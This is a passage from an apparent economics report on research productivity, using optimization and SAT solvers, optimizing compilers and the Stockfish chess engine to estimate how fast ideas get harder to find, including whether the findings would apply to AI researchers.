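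Most of that estimate depends on the link between college expansion and unequal earnings, which is the weaker part of the argument. Employers may have come to pay more for the same differences in ability, in which case the estimate is too high. Other evidence at least points in the same direction. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare people in two long-running surveys, which began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later survey scored lower on an aptitude test, but other workers did not. Ekerdt and Wu also compare patents from the same year and find that, after adjusting for field, inventors who first patented in the 2010s received over 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The newer inventors' inexperience could explain part of that gap.

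With a simple count of researchers, Ekerdt and Wu get a β of 1.8 for the American economy. When they allow for the falling ability of researchers, long-run growth is 1.85 times as high. Long-run growth in these models is proportional to 1/β, so β must fall to just under 1, and the returns to research, r, must rise from about 0.56 to about 1. If the labor force grows by 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by about 1 percent a year instead of 0.56 percent.

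Ekerdt and Wu's final β is low partly because they start from 1.8, whereas Bloom and colleagues start from just over 3, with data that go back to the 1930s. A 49 percent loss of ability over 57 years is about 1.2 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues tried a similar adjustment as a check, adding one percentage point to annual wage growth, and it lowered their β only to about 2.5. Falling ability therefore matters in both sets of data, but whether it accounts for half of the measured difficulty or a fifth depends on the period and on how one counts researchers.

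Ekerdt and Wu call this loss transitional. It depends on the share of people who do research, so it should stop once that share stops rising. But duplication would continue as long as the population grew.

### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) proposed that ideas are getting harder to find because people must learn more before they can discover anything. He called this the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers spend more of their careers reaching its frontier, or they specialize more narrowly and need more colleagues to cover the rest. Bloom and colleagues cite his evidence that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and that research teams have grown.

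AI research shows similar signs. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, examined AI papers from 1983 to 2023 and found that the average paper cited more earlier work and had more authors over time. Both are indirect measures. Search engines have made it easier to find papers to cite, and larger experiments need more people whether or not researchers have more to learn.

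The burden of knowledge and declining ability are hard to tell apart in patent records. An inventor who needs longer to learn the field will look less productive in the first ten years, which are the years Ekerdt and Wu compare. They accept that this could explain some of the decline they found.

### Which explanations would apply to machines

Fishing out concerns the ideas that remain, so it would hold back any researcher, human or machine. The other explanations concern the people who look for ideas, or what companies and markets do with them.

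Declining ability comes from drawing more people into research, so it doesn't apply to copies of one AI system, which are all equally able. The burden of knowledge applies in part. It grows with the stock of knowledge, so it is indistinguishable from fishing out in data on human researchers and raises the measured β. An AI system also has to learn the field, but its developers can train it once and copy the result, whereas each human generation has to learn it from scratch. To that extent, a β estimated from human research is too high for automated researchers.

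If the average ability of chip researchers declined as fast as Ekerdt and Wu estimate for researchers in general, correcting for this would reduce the annual fall in their research productivity from 6.8 percent to about 5.6 percent. Weak competition and slow diffusion cannot explain much of the fall in research productivity, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on who gains market share. These explanations are more convincing for national productivity, because an invention raises it only once companies use it.

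An AI developer that finds a way to run its models with less computation can use it on its own chips immediately, so the slow spread of new ideas would do little to hold back AI research. It could still delay the benefits to everyone else, which is why the Economic Innovation Group doubts that millions of AI researchers would automatically bring a productivity boom.

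## Solvers for optimization and logic problems

Researchers can run old programs on new computers to measure separately how much better methods and better chips have sped up computing. Some of the most careful measurements concern solvers, general-purpose programs that take a mathematical description of a problem and return the best solution or a proof that there is none. Airlines, railways, power companies and sports leagues use them to draw up plans and schedules.

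### Benches, chairs and guest lists

Suppose a workshop earns $50 on a bench and $40 on a chair. A bench takes 6 planks and 1 hour of work, a chair takes 4 planks and 2 hours, and the workshop has 24 planks and 6 hours. Finding the most profitable quantities is a linear program if the quantities may be fractions, because the profit and the limits are sums of the quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. The best answer is 3 benches and 1.5 chairs, which earns $210.

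The workshop can't sell half a chair, so its problem is really a mixed-integer program, in which some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. Rounding the first answer gives either 3 benches and 2 chairs, which need more planks than the workshop has, or 3 benches and 1 chair, which earn only $190. The best plan is 4 benches and no chairs, which earns $200. Most business problems are of this type, because decisions such as whether to open a factory are also represented by whole numbers (0 for no, 1 for yes).

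SAT solvers, named after the word "satisfiability," check whether a set of rules about true-or-false statements can all be satisfied at once. Suppose Ann or Ben must attend a meeting, Ann comes only if Ben does, and Ben comes only if Carol does. Inviting Ben and Carol satisfies all three rules. If Ben also refuses to attend with Carol, no guest list works, and the solver has to prove it. Engineers check chip designs this way by writing the design and a possible error as rules. If nothing satisfies all the rules, the error cannot happen. Three guests allow only eight possible lists, but 300 allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

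### Old and new codes on one computer

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and their successors from around 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. To measure hardware progress, they ran unchanged solver code on a Pentium III and on the modern computer.

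| Source of progress | Speed-up over about 20 years | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 20-fold | 16% |
| Linear solvers | 9-fold | 12% |
| Mixed-integer solvers | 50-fold | 22% |

Better hardware and software together made solving mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

The software figures are averages over problems that both the old and new codes could solve within a day. These were 56 of the 60 linear programs but only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs. In the most recent of the three benchmark collections, the old codes could not solve 149 of 240 problems in 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new codes typically solved each of these in less than two minutes. Nobody knows how long the old codes would have taken, so the 50-fold average leaves out these problems, where software improved most.

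If each unsolved problem were counted as if the old code had finished at 24 hours, the speed-up on those 149 problems would be at least 830. Koch and colleagues advise against including such numbers in the average, because the result then depends on the time limit the experimenter chooses. On the same benchmark, the overall speed-up is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a one-day limit.

Other choices favor the new codes. Solver companies had tuned their products on these public benchmarks. The new solvers could also use eight processor cores, while the old mixed-integer codes could use only one. The hardware test didn't capture the benefit of extra cores, so some of the apparent software progress comes from additional hardware.

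Still, faster computers could not have replaced the better software. The old codes solved only 14 more problems when given 24 hours instead of 2, which is twelve times as much computing time.

### How a mixed-integer solver works

A mixed-integer solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. For the workshop, this gives 1.5 chairs and a profit of $210, which no whole-number plan can beat. The solver then splits the problem into two branches. With at least 2 chairs, the best plan earns $180. With at most 1 chair, the best fractional plan earns about $207, so this branch might contain a better whole-number plan, and the solver splits it again. With at most 3 benches, the best plan earns $190, and with at least 4, it earns $200. No remaining branch can beat $200, so the search ends. This method, called branch-and-bound, has been in commercial use since the 1960s. Large problems can require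 millions of branches, and most later techniques are meant to reduce that number.

Cutting planes are extra limits that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number plan. Halving the plank limit gives 3 × benches + 2 × chairs ≤ 12, and the hour limit is benches + 2 × chairs ≤ 6. Adding the two gives 4 × (benches + chairs) ≤ 18, so the total number of items is at most 4.5, and because items must be whole, at most 4. With that limit added, the linear program gives 4 benches and no chairs, so the solver never needs to branch.

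Presolve simplifies a problem before the search starts, for example by removing redundant limits and tightening loose ones. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives a small example. The solver must find the largest possible sum of two whole numbers, x and y, which may be negative, given that 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Without presolve, branch-and-bound never finishes, because it can keep raising one number and lowering the other forever. Presolve divides the limit by two and rounds down, which immediately shows that the sum is at most zero. A customer's model with only 51 variables had the same flaw, and the solver explored 32 million branches over 1.4 days without making progress.

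The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the region of allowed plans, improving the profit as it goes. The dual simplex method starts from a plan whose profit is higher than the limits allow and repairs the broken limits one by one. This suits branch-and-bound because each split or cut adds a limit that the previous answer breaks, and the solver can usually repair that answer in a few steps instead of starting over.

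### Thirty years of unused theory

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, tested twelve releases of CPLEX on identical machines. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes how he ran each release on 1,892 real-world problems and compared its speed with that of the previous release. Nearly every release was clearly faster than the one before. The largest gains came from a 1994 release that was about 5.5 times faster, because the dual simplex method had matured, and a 1998 release that was more than 10 times faster.

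The 1998 gain came largely from old ideas. Ralph Gomory had published cutting-plane methods in the 1950s, and other mathematicians extended the theory through the 1970s. In 1983 and again in 1987, researchers modified commercial solvers to show that cutting planes and presolve could solve real problems that had seemed intractable. The companies selling solvers adopted almost none of this work, and until the late 1990s their products still searched much as they had in the 1970s. The CPLEX team then set out to include as many of the neglected ideas as possible. The dual simplex method, proposed in 1954, had also been underused. For decades, solvers used it only inside branch-and-bound.

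This backlog complicates estimates of the returns to research, r. Comparing 1990s progress with 1990s research effort credits that decade's developers with work that mathematicians had done up to forty years earlier. A backlog also makes a field look more fertile while programmers are working through it than after they finish, even if researchers discover ideas at a constant rate. In mixed-integer programming, the scarce input before 1998 seems to have been people who would turn known ideas into reliable code.

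By the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of work on the simplex method for linear programming, specialists thought the method had little room left to improve. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a practical method that cuts through the interior of the region of allowed plans instead of following its edges, as simplex does. His paper set off a burst of work on both approaches. Bixby estimates that better algorithms alone made CPLEX's linear solver 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004. On one production-planning problem with about 1.6 million variables, the 1988 version took 29.8 days and the 2003 version took 59 seconds on the same computer. He reports that the standard algorithms hardly improved after 2004, so no single value of β fits the whole history, as with cancer research.

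Bixby's total for mixed-integer solvers needs more caution. It is a factor of 29,000, found by multiplying the gains of all the releases from 1991 to 2007. Andrea Lodi, whose study Koch and colleagues review, compared the first and last of those releases directly and found a factor of only 68. The 1991 version solved just 15 percent of Lodi's problems before the time limit, so the direct comparison counts as finished many problems that this version might never have solved. Bixby's method partly avoids this, because it compares neighboring releases on problems that at least one of them could solve. But each step then measures progress on a different, gradually harder set of problems, and any single problem may not have become 29,000 times faster to solve. A factor of 29,000 corresponds to growth of 90 percent a year, and a factor of 68 to 30 percent. The formula for r measures growth rates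 in logarithms, which here differ by a factor of 2.4, so any estimate of r would differ by the same factor.

### SAT solvers and the time leap

Early SAT solvers guessed that a statement was true, worked out what followed, and backed up when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s researchers added a technique called conflict-driven clause learning, which nearly all leading solvers still use. When a set of guesses leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which of them caused it and adds a rule that forbids that combination, so it never tries it again.

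*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared software with hardware by running old and new solvers on both old and new computers. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved by the three solvers in each group and, in brackets, the number solved by at least one of them.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
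|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

Fichte and colleagues found that new solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new one. When they pooled each group's results, the two groups tied, and they concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

The table also shows how much software and hardware depend on each other. New software alone added about 41 solved problems and new hardware alone about 27, but together they added 138. The winner of the 2019 competition solved 195 problems on the new computer and only 77 on the old one, fewer than the best old solver did on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines. Some recent software progress may therefore have been possible only because hardware improved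 too.

Two snapshots twenty years apart can't show whether progress slowed in between. Some prominent SAT researchers have said that the field had no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) answered them in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* by rerunning competition winners and other historic solvers spanning thirty years on the same hardware. Of the 400 problems in the 2022 competition, a solver from 1997 solved 7, one from 2001 solved 47, one from 2008 solved 190, one from 2014 solved 205 and one from 2021 solved 284. Progress nearly stalled between 2008 and 2014, then picked up again.

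Recent competition problems may favor recent solvers, because people submit problems that are hard for the solvers of the time. On the 300 problems from 2011, the 2008 solver solved 193 and the 2022 winner solved 249, a smaller but still substantial gain.

### Graphics processors and AI agents

In 2020, according to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading linear or mixed-integer solvers used graphics processors, the chips on which AI systems run. The standard algorithms spend much of their time solving systems of equations based on huge tables made up almost entirely of zeros, and graphics processors handle such work poorly.

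First-order methods improve a rough answer in a long series of small steps instead of solving systems of equations. Each step requires little more than multiplying the table by a list of numbers, and graphics processors can do many of these multiplications at once. Google researchers released a linear solver of this kind, PDLP, in 2021, and versions for graphics processors followed. Reaching a very precise answer can take a great many steps, so the approach is most useful for problems too large for the older algorithms. These methods also make hardware and software progress harder to separate, since a method that is slower than its alternatives on an ordinary processor may be faster on a graphics processor.

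AI systems have started to write solvers. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project led by the chip maker NVIDIA that gave AI agents the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. One language model planned changes and another wrote them. A cluster of 800 computing nodes then tested each new version on the 2024 problems, and the results guided the next round. After 70 rounds, the researchers tested the best versions on problems from the 2025 competition, which they had not used during development. The top AI-written solver solved 347 problems, compared with 334 for the best human-designed entry on the same machines.

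Each year between 2014 and 2021, human developers improved solvers enough to solve about 11 more problems from the 2022 set that Biere and colleagues used. The agents' lead of 13 problems looks like about a year of human progress, though the comparison is loose because the problem sets differ. The agents also started from the best human work. They improved most in the first five to ten rounds, when they combined strengths of the five original solvers, and less in later rounds. Agents that began without rules written by humans did consistently worse.

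Other researchers apply language models to smaller parts of the problem. *AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses them to improve the rules of thumb inside a SAT solver, while *FormuEvo* (2026) uses them to find ways of restating a mixed-integer problem so that existing solvers handle it faster. The annual SAT competition now has separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*).

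New techniques from specialists also still matter. The main-track winner in July 2026 combined an established solver with Satsuma, a recent tool for exploiting symmetry. If two trucks in a delivery plan are identical, for example, swapping them changes nothing, and a solver that detects this can skip half the plans. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group in Karlsruhe, the winner solved 276 problems with up to 5,000 seconds for each. The group's own program, which also uses Satsuma, solved 300 with 32 processor cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The larger setup had five times as much total processor time but solved only one more problem. Some of that time was wasted because 800 cores are hard to coordinate, but the result agrees with Koch and colleagues' finding for mixed-integer programs that more computing power alone makes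 few new problems solvable.

### Have the gains slowed?

| Solvers | Period | Total speed-up | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66% |
| Linear, best available | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX | 1997–2002 | 12-fold | 64% |
| Mixed-integer, CPLEX | 2002–2012 | 4.7-fold | 17% |
| Mixed-integer, Gurobi | 2009–2017 | 43-fold | 60% |
| Mixed-integer, best available | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |

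Progress in linear solvers clearly slowed. The evidence for mixed-integer solvers is mixed. The two CPLEX rows, which come from studies that Koch and colleagues review, suggest a sharp slowdown after the backlog of theory ran out. The Gurobi row suggests no slowdown, but it multiplies the gains that the company measured for successive releases on its own collection of problems, a method that gives high figures. Koch and colleagues observe that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last, as one would expect if ideas were being fished out, but they add that every release still brought significant improvements. Researchers also continue to publish new presolve techniques, as in *Exploiting Variable Implications in Presolve for Mixed Integer Programming* (2026).

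### How many people did the work?

Estimating r also requires the growth rate of research effort, which is poorly documented. The leading mixed-integer solvers are commercial products, and no public series shows how many people have worked on them. Koch and colleagues could not establish which features each company had added. A little more is known about open-source projects. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), a report on a leading open-source solver, has at least 20 authors, but an author list doesn't show how much time each person spent or how the team has grown.

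Erdil and colleagues avoided this problem by counting everyone who had published papers on a subject. They estimated r at 3.5 for SAT solvers, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 6.9, and at 1.1 for linear programming, with a range of 0.2 to 3.1. Solver speed is a form of running efficiency, so r = 1 is a meaningful threshold here. But each estimate is based on a single growth rate. The count of authors also includes many people who only apply solvers to their own problems, and it leaves out company developers who don't publish.

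Another weakness of the SAT estimate is that it relies on an assumed speed-up, because Fichte and colleagues counted solved problems and did not measure speed. They found that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware doubled in speed every two years and gave software the same rate, which implies a gain of more than 1,400-fold over 21 years. But Koch and colleagues found that old solver code ran only about 20 times faster on a modern computer than on one from around 2001. If hardware sped up SAT solvers by a similar amount and software merely matched it, software efficiency doubled only every four or five years. Dividing growth rates then gives an r of about 1.8, compared with 4.2 under the original assumption.

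Nobody has published an estimate of r for mixed-integer solvers, but dividing growth rates gives a rough one. By this shortcut, r would be below 1 only if research effort had grown more than 50-fold between 2001 and 2020. If effort grew about fourfold, as the number of authors writing about linear programming did by Erdil and colleagues' count, r would be about 2.7. A value above 1 therefore seems likely. The exact figure is very uncertain, because the shortcut overstates r when progress is slowing, and part of the 50-fold gain may have come from theory that mathematicians had worked out before 2001.

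## Optimizing compilers

An optimizing compiler translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor and tries to make the resulting program run faster. It mostly has to keep the algorithm the programmer chose, while solver developers can replace an algorithm with a completely different one as long as the answers stay correct. Better compilers have rarely made programs more than about 4 percent faster per year, compared with 22 percent for mixed-integer solvers.

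Compilers improve code in a series of steps called passes, each of which targets a particular kind of waste. Suppose a program goes through a million measurements and multiplies each one by length ÷ steps. If neither number changes along the way, the compiler can move the division ahead of the loop, so that the program does it once instead of a million times. But if the list of measurements is empty and "steps" is zero, the original program never divides, while the rearranged one divides by zero and may crash. The compiler can therefore move the division only if it can establish that doing so is safe.

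GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers, let programmers choose how much optimization to apply. The setting -O0 turns off most optimization, -O1 to -O3 turn on progressively more passes, and -Oz optimizes for the smallest program.

### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke about Moore's law, that compiler research doubles the speed of programs every 18 years. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott 2001) gives the arithmetic. If programs run four times as fast when compiled with optimization as without it, and compiler research has been going on for 36 years, then speed has doubled twice, or once every 18 years, which is about 4 percent a year. Proebsting chose the fourfold speedup and the 36 years to arrive at 18.

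Scott then ran the experiment on a 600-megahertz workstation with SPEC95, a standard collection of test programs. Optimization made the integer programs, which do everyday work such as compressing files, 3.3 times as fast on average. It made the floating-point programs, which do scientific calculations, 8.1 times as fast on average, though individual programs ranged from 3.5 to 17 times. Scott dates the start of compiler research to 1955, so these gains work out to 2.8 percent a year for integer programs and 4.9 percent for floating-point ones.

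The method is seriously flawed because Scott's compiler still cleaned up its code somewhat with optimization switched off, which made the measured gap too small. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, reject this kind of test because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. For the floating-point result, Scott compiled the unoptimized versions with GNU's Fortran compiler but took the optimized scores from the computer's manufacturer, so some of the 8.1 may reflect the difference between two compilers. A single ratio also cannot show whether most of the gain came in the 1960s or the 1990s.

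### Successive releases on one machine

A better test is to run old and new releases of one compiler on the same programs and computer. Lopes and Regehr, who suspect that even 4 percent a year is too high, point out that this is easy over a few years but hard over decades, because every release has to support the same machine and programs. The longest comparisons cover about ten years.

| Releases | Test programs | Gain in speed | Gain per year |
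|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5 (2003–2010) | SPEC2000, integer | 0.6–1.4% per release | about 1% |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8 (about 6 years) | SPEC2000, integer, 64-bit | 10% | 1.7% |
| GCC 4.2 to 4.8 (about 6 years) | SPEC2000, floating-point, 64-bit | 21% | 3.2% |
| LLVM 2.7 to 11 (2010–2020) | One 3D-graphics library | 10–20% | 1–2% |
| GCC 5 to 14 (9 years) | One computer-generated program | 37% | 3.6% |
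| GCC 8 to an early GCC 12 (about 3 years) | 140 tests | almost none | about 0% |
| GCC 13 to 15 (2 years) | SPEC 2017, integer | 5.9% | 2.9% |

The first three rows use measurements by Vladimir Makarov, a compiler engineer at Red Hat. *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* (2012) analyzed his results for nine releases, all tested on a Pentium 4 processor. It concluded that either seven years of new optimizations had made no significant difference or the benchmark no longer measured them properly. A few floating-point programs gained about 12 percent per release in 32-bit code, but that estimate is very uncertain. Readers objected that the settings prevented newer releases from using the features of newer chips. In *The importance of using a fresh version of GCC* (2014), Makarov tested each release with close to its best settings on a more recent Intel processor and found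 larger gains.

The LLVM figures come from a 2022 blog post, *On Proebsting's Law*, which has the same title as Scott's paper. Its author compiled a graphics library that experts had tuned by hand, which probably left the compiler less to do. LLVM 11 took more than twice as long as LLVM 2.7 to compile it, and a few routines ran up to 5 percent slower. The author suggested changing the law to one doubling every 50 years.

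The highest rate in the table comes from *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025), which introduced a tool that generates test programs. Over nine years of GCC releases, the running time of one generated program fell by 27 percent at -O3, while its compile time rose by 42 percent. The speedup almost matches Proebsting's rate, but it was measured on a single artificial program. Phoronix's *GCC 8 Through GCC 11 Stable Plus GCC 12 Compiler Benchmarks* reports "fairly flat" overall performance across 140 tests of open-source software on one Intel machine.

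The latest figures come from *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, in which the Linux company SUSE compared GCC 15 with GCC 13 on a recent AMD processor. One video encoder ran faster with GCC 15 because it chose better widths for the chip's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. GCC 13 had used the widest ones in loops too short to benefit from them. Another program, which does floating-point arithmetic, lost 45 percent of its speed because its busiest loop happened to land at a memory address that slowed it down. Such an accident can outweigh ten years of ordinary compiler progress, so results from one or two programs are weak evidence.

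Newer compilers are not always better. *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015) reports a program for which an eight-year-old release of the PathScale compiler produced faster code than the then-current GCC and LLVM.

### Why the gains are small

Compiler developers may have found most of the large gains early. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* found that -O1 made automatically generated programs 2.76 times as fast as unoptimized code, and -O3 made them 2.80 times as fast, so the additional passes in -O3 contributed very little. The comparison doesn't fully separate old ideas from new ones, though, because developers keep improving the basic passes too. Between GCC 5 and GCC 14, running time fell by 32 percent at -O1, slightly more than at -O3.

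Compilers must preserve a program's behavior, which also rules out many speed-ups. Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. By default, a compiler must keep the programmer's order even when another would be faster. When SUSE engineers let GCC 14 relax such rules, the floating-point programs in SPEC 2017 ran over 13 percent faster on average, and one ran over 60 percent faster. With GCC 15, the average gain was 7 percent. Developers of AI models have more freedom, because a model's answers can change slightly as long as they are equally good.

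Compiler developers also spend time on correctness and other work that doesn't make old benchmarks run faster. LLVM's collection of small code simplifications had grown to 30,000 lines by 2018, and Lopes and Regehr report that an automated bug-finding tool had identified it as the compiler's buggiest file. They add that compiler teams have to support new languages and processors and respond to security flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which let programs steal data by exploiting how processors work. GCC 16, released in 2026, added support for new AMD and Arm chips, more C++ features and the language Algol 68, according to Phoronix's *GCC 16 Compiler Delivering Some Decent Performance Gains Over GCC 15*.

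Speed tests on old programs also miss some of the benefit of optimization. Modern languages let programmers write in a more convenient style that would be very slow if the compiler did not remove the overhead. Programmers may use a better compiler to make programming easier instead of making programs faster, and a benchmark written in plain C does not measure that benefit. *moores law of code optimization* (2015) mentions that some compiler techniques eventually become part of the processor. Their benefits then count as hardware progress.

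These explanations imply different things about β, the difficulty parameter. If the easy gains are gone, β is above zero. Strict rules about behavior could make every improvement hard to find from the start without making later ones harder. If developers moved to other work, research effort on speed grew less than the total number of compiler developers, and using that total to measure effort would overestimate β.

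### The theorem that no compiler is perfect

Computer scientists have proved that nobody can write a perfect optimizing compiler, a result they jokingly call the full employment theorem for compiler writers. Such a compiler would always produce the smallest possible program with the same behavior as the original. The smallest program that runs forever without printing anything is a single instruction that jumps back to itself, so a perfect compiler would reduce every such program to that instruction. You could then identify these programs by checking whether the compiler's output is that instruction. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can identify them in every case, so a perfect compiler cannot exist.

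It follows that every compiler can be improved, but the improvement may be tiny. For any compiler, you could find a program it compiles badly and add a rule that recognizes that program and outputs a better version. The new compiler would be strictly better, but almost nobody would notice. Even if there were always more such rules to add, all of them together might improve the programs people actually use by only 1 percent. To find out how much room for improvement is left, researchers have to look for faster code and measure it.

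### Improvements found by machines

Researchers have automated part of that search for decades. A superoptimizer takes a short piece of code and searches for the most efficient equivalent, often using a solver to prove that the two always give the same result. Lopes and Regehr give an example that isolates and flips the last bit of a number in three instructions, which an equivalent version does in two. They propose turning such discoveries into general rules that the compiler can apply everywhere. *Dataflow Analyses and Compiler Optimizations that Use Them, for Free*, a post on Regehr's blog, predicts that taking humans out of this process will make it "orders of magnitude faster."

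Changing the order of passes offers more room for improvement. One pass can create or destroy opportunities for another, and trying every order would take far too long, so compilers use a fixed sequence that works reasonably well for most programs. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) describes a search that also undoes optimizations to escape bad choices. On the files tested, the search produced code that ran over 20 percent faster than LLVM's and over 30 percent faster than GCC's, both at -O3. At the rates in the table, gains of that size would take roughly a decade.

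Most recent results with language models concern program size rather than speed. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, reports that the best reduction in size by such systems, compared with LLVM's -Oz setting, was 3.0 percent in 2023, 7.3 percent in 2024 and 8.5 percent in 2025. *GRACE* (2025), which groups similar programs and reuses sequences of passes that worked well for each group, reduced the number of instructions by 10.3 percent on a newer version of LLVM. The reduction was 24 percent on one collection of programs and under 3 percent on another.

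Sorting is the best-known case in standard libraries, which supply ready-made routines for common tasks. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaDev system, which learns by trial and error, had found shorter instruction sequences for sorting three to five items. LLVM's C++ library adopted them, which made sorting up to 70 percent faster for very short lists but only about 1.7 percent faster for lists of more than 250,000 items.

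Finding faster code for one program is easier than improving the compiler for everyone. *Collective Mind, Part II* found that the best settings for one class of images could considerably slow the same program down on another class. Many users also leave existing gains unused. SUSE's engineers made the SPEC 2017 integer programs 15.6 percent faster at -O2 by letting GCC 15 optimize each program as a whole and use a recording of an earlier run. That gain equals about five years' progress at the latest rate, and getting it takes extra work when building the software but no new ideas.

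### How much research went into it

Nobody seems to have published a count of compiler researchers over time. *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, a post on Regehr's blog, guesses that "probably a few thousand people" work on optimization. A single guess gives no growth rate, which is needed to calculate r, the returns to research.

Suppose compilers have made programs 2 percent faster each year. If research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, the rate that Bloom and colleagues found for American research as a whole, r would be about 0.5. For r to be above 1, effort must have grown by less than 2 percent a year, the rate at which it would double every 35 years. That is possible if most of the new developers worked on languages, chips and security rather than on optimization.

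If the number of people working on speed stayed constant, steady gains of 2 percent a year would imply a β of zero, and the speed measurements alone can't rule this out. Scott's average gain for integer programs was 2.8 percent a year up to about 2000. Later tests found gains between zero and 3.6 percent a year, but the methods differ too much to establish a slowdown. Compilers are therefore good evidence that a mature software field can advance slowly for decades, but weak evidence about how quickly its ideas are getting harder to find.

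## Chess engines and image classifiers

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine and one of the strongest in the world. Unlike compilers, it has public records of both the research and the resulting progress. Erdil and colleagues used these records to estimate the difficulty parameter β and the duplication parameter λ separately. They also estimated r, the returns to research, for image-recognition programs and programs that learn by trial and error, but from much sparser data.

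### How Stockfish improves

A chess engine looks ahead through millions of possible sequences of moves and scores the positions it reaches. Developers can improve the search, for instance by making it abandon bad moves sooner, or they can improve the scoring. Anyone can propose a change to the open-source engine Stockfish. Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers, then plays the altered program against the current one until the results show with reasonable confidence whether the change helps. The project normally adopts a change only if it passes this test.

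Most successful changes to a chess engine make it only slightly stronger. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player who is 100 points stronger than an opponent scores about 64 percent on average. A change worth 2 points raises the expected score from 50 percent to 50.3 percent, and it takes tens of thousands of games to distinguish that gain from luck.

To fit Jones's equation, Erdil and colleagues had to convert Elo points into a measure of efficiency. An engine plays better when it has more time to compute, and the Stockfish project had measured by how much. In their conversion, a gain of 99 points equals the gain from doubling the computer's speed, so a version 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. This is a form of running efficiency, so r = 1 is a meaningful threshold for chess.

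They measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. Their data start in 2013 and include 255 measurements of strength. Unlike a count of published authors, a test count records work done specifically on Stockfish. But it combines two inputs, the ideas that developers want to try and the computing power that volunteers provide, and it leaves out research that the developers borrowed from elsewhere.

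The conversion from Elo points could also introduce error, because it uses the same rate throughout. As engines approach perfect play, more games end in draws, and doubling the speed probably gains fewer points than it used to. If so, recent improvements were equivalent to larger speedups than the conversion assumes, and the estimate of r is too low.

### Fitting the equation

Suppose Fishtest ran the same number of tests every year, and Stockfish's efficiency rose from 1 to 4, then to 9, then to 16. Its percentage growth would fall and its absolute gains would rise, but the square root of efficiency would go up by one each year. In Jones's equation, constant research effort makes A^β rise in equal steps. The square root is the power of 0.5, so β is 0.5 in this example.

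Suppose the number of tests quadruples the following year and the square root of efficiency rises by two instead of one, taking efficiency from 16 to 36. Quadrupling the tests has doubled the rise in the square root. Since 4^0.5 = 2, λ is also 0.5.

Progress is irregular, so no pair of values fits every measurement. Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that selects the values of β and λ under which the actual record would have been most probable. The method required them to assume how random variation is distributed. If it followed a bell curve, a leap as large as one Stockfish made in 2020 would be practically impossible, and the fit could distort β and λ to account for it. They therefore chose a family of distributions that allows occasional large jumps upward. To see how much the estimates depended on chance, they repeated the fit on 100 resampled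 versions of the data.

The method can separate the two parameters in chess because the number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency. In other fields, research and output tend to rise together.

### A value just below one

| Parameter | Best estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β (difficulty) | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| λ (duplication) | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The estimate of λ means that doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only about 31 percent. The estimate of β means that each doubling of Stockfish's efficiency lowered the growth rate from a given number of tests by about 28 percent. Ideas for improving Stockfish were therefore getting harder to find, though far more slowly than ideas for raising crop yields.

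A standard error of 0.15 puts the 95 percent interval for r at roughly 0.53 to 1.12. Because the interval includes 1, the data can't establish whether progress in a technology like Stockfish would speed up or slow down if the software did its own research. Slowing down is more likely, because the chance that r is above 1 is about 12 percent if the error follows a bell curve.

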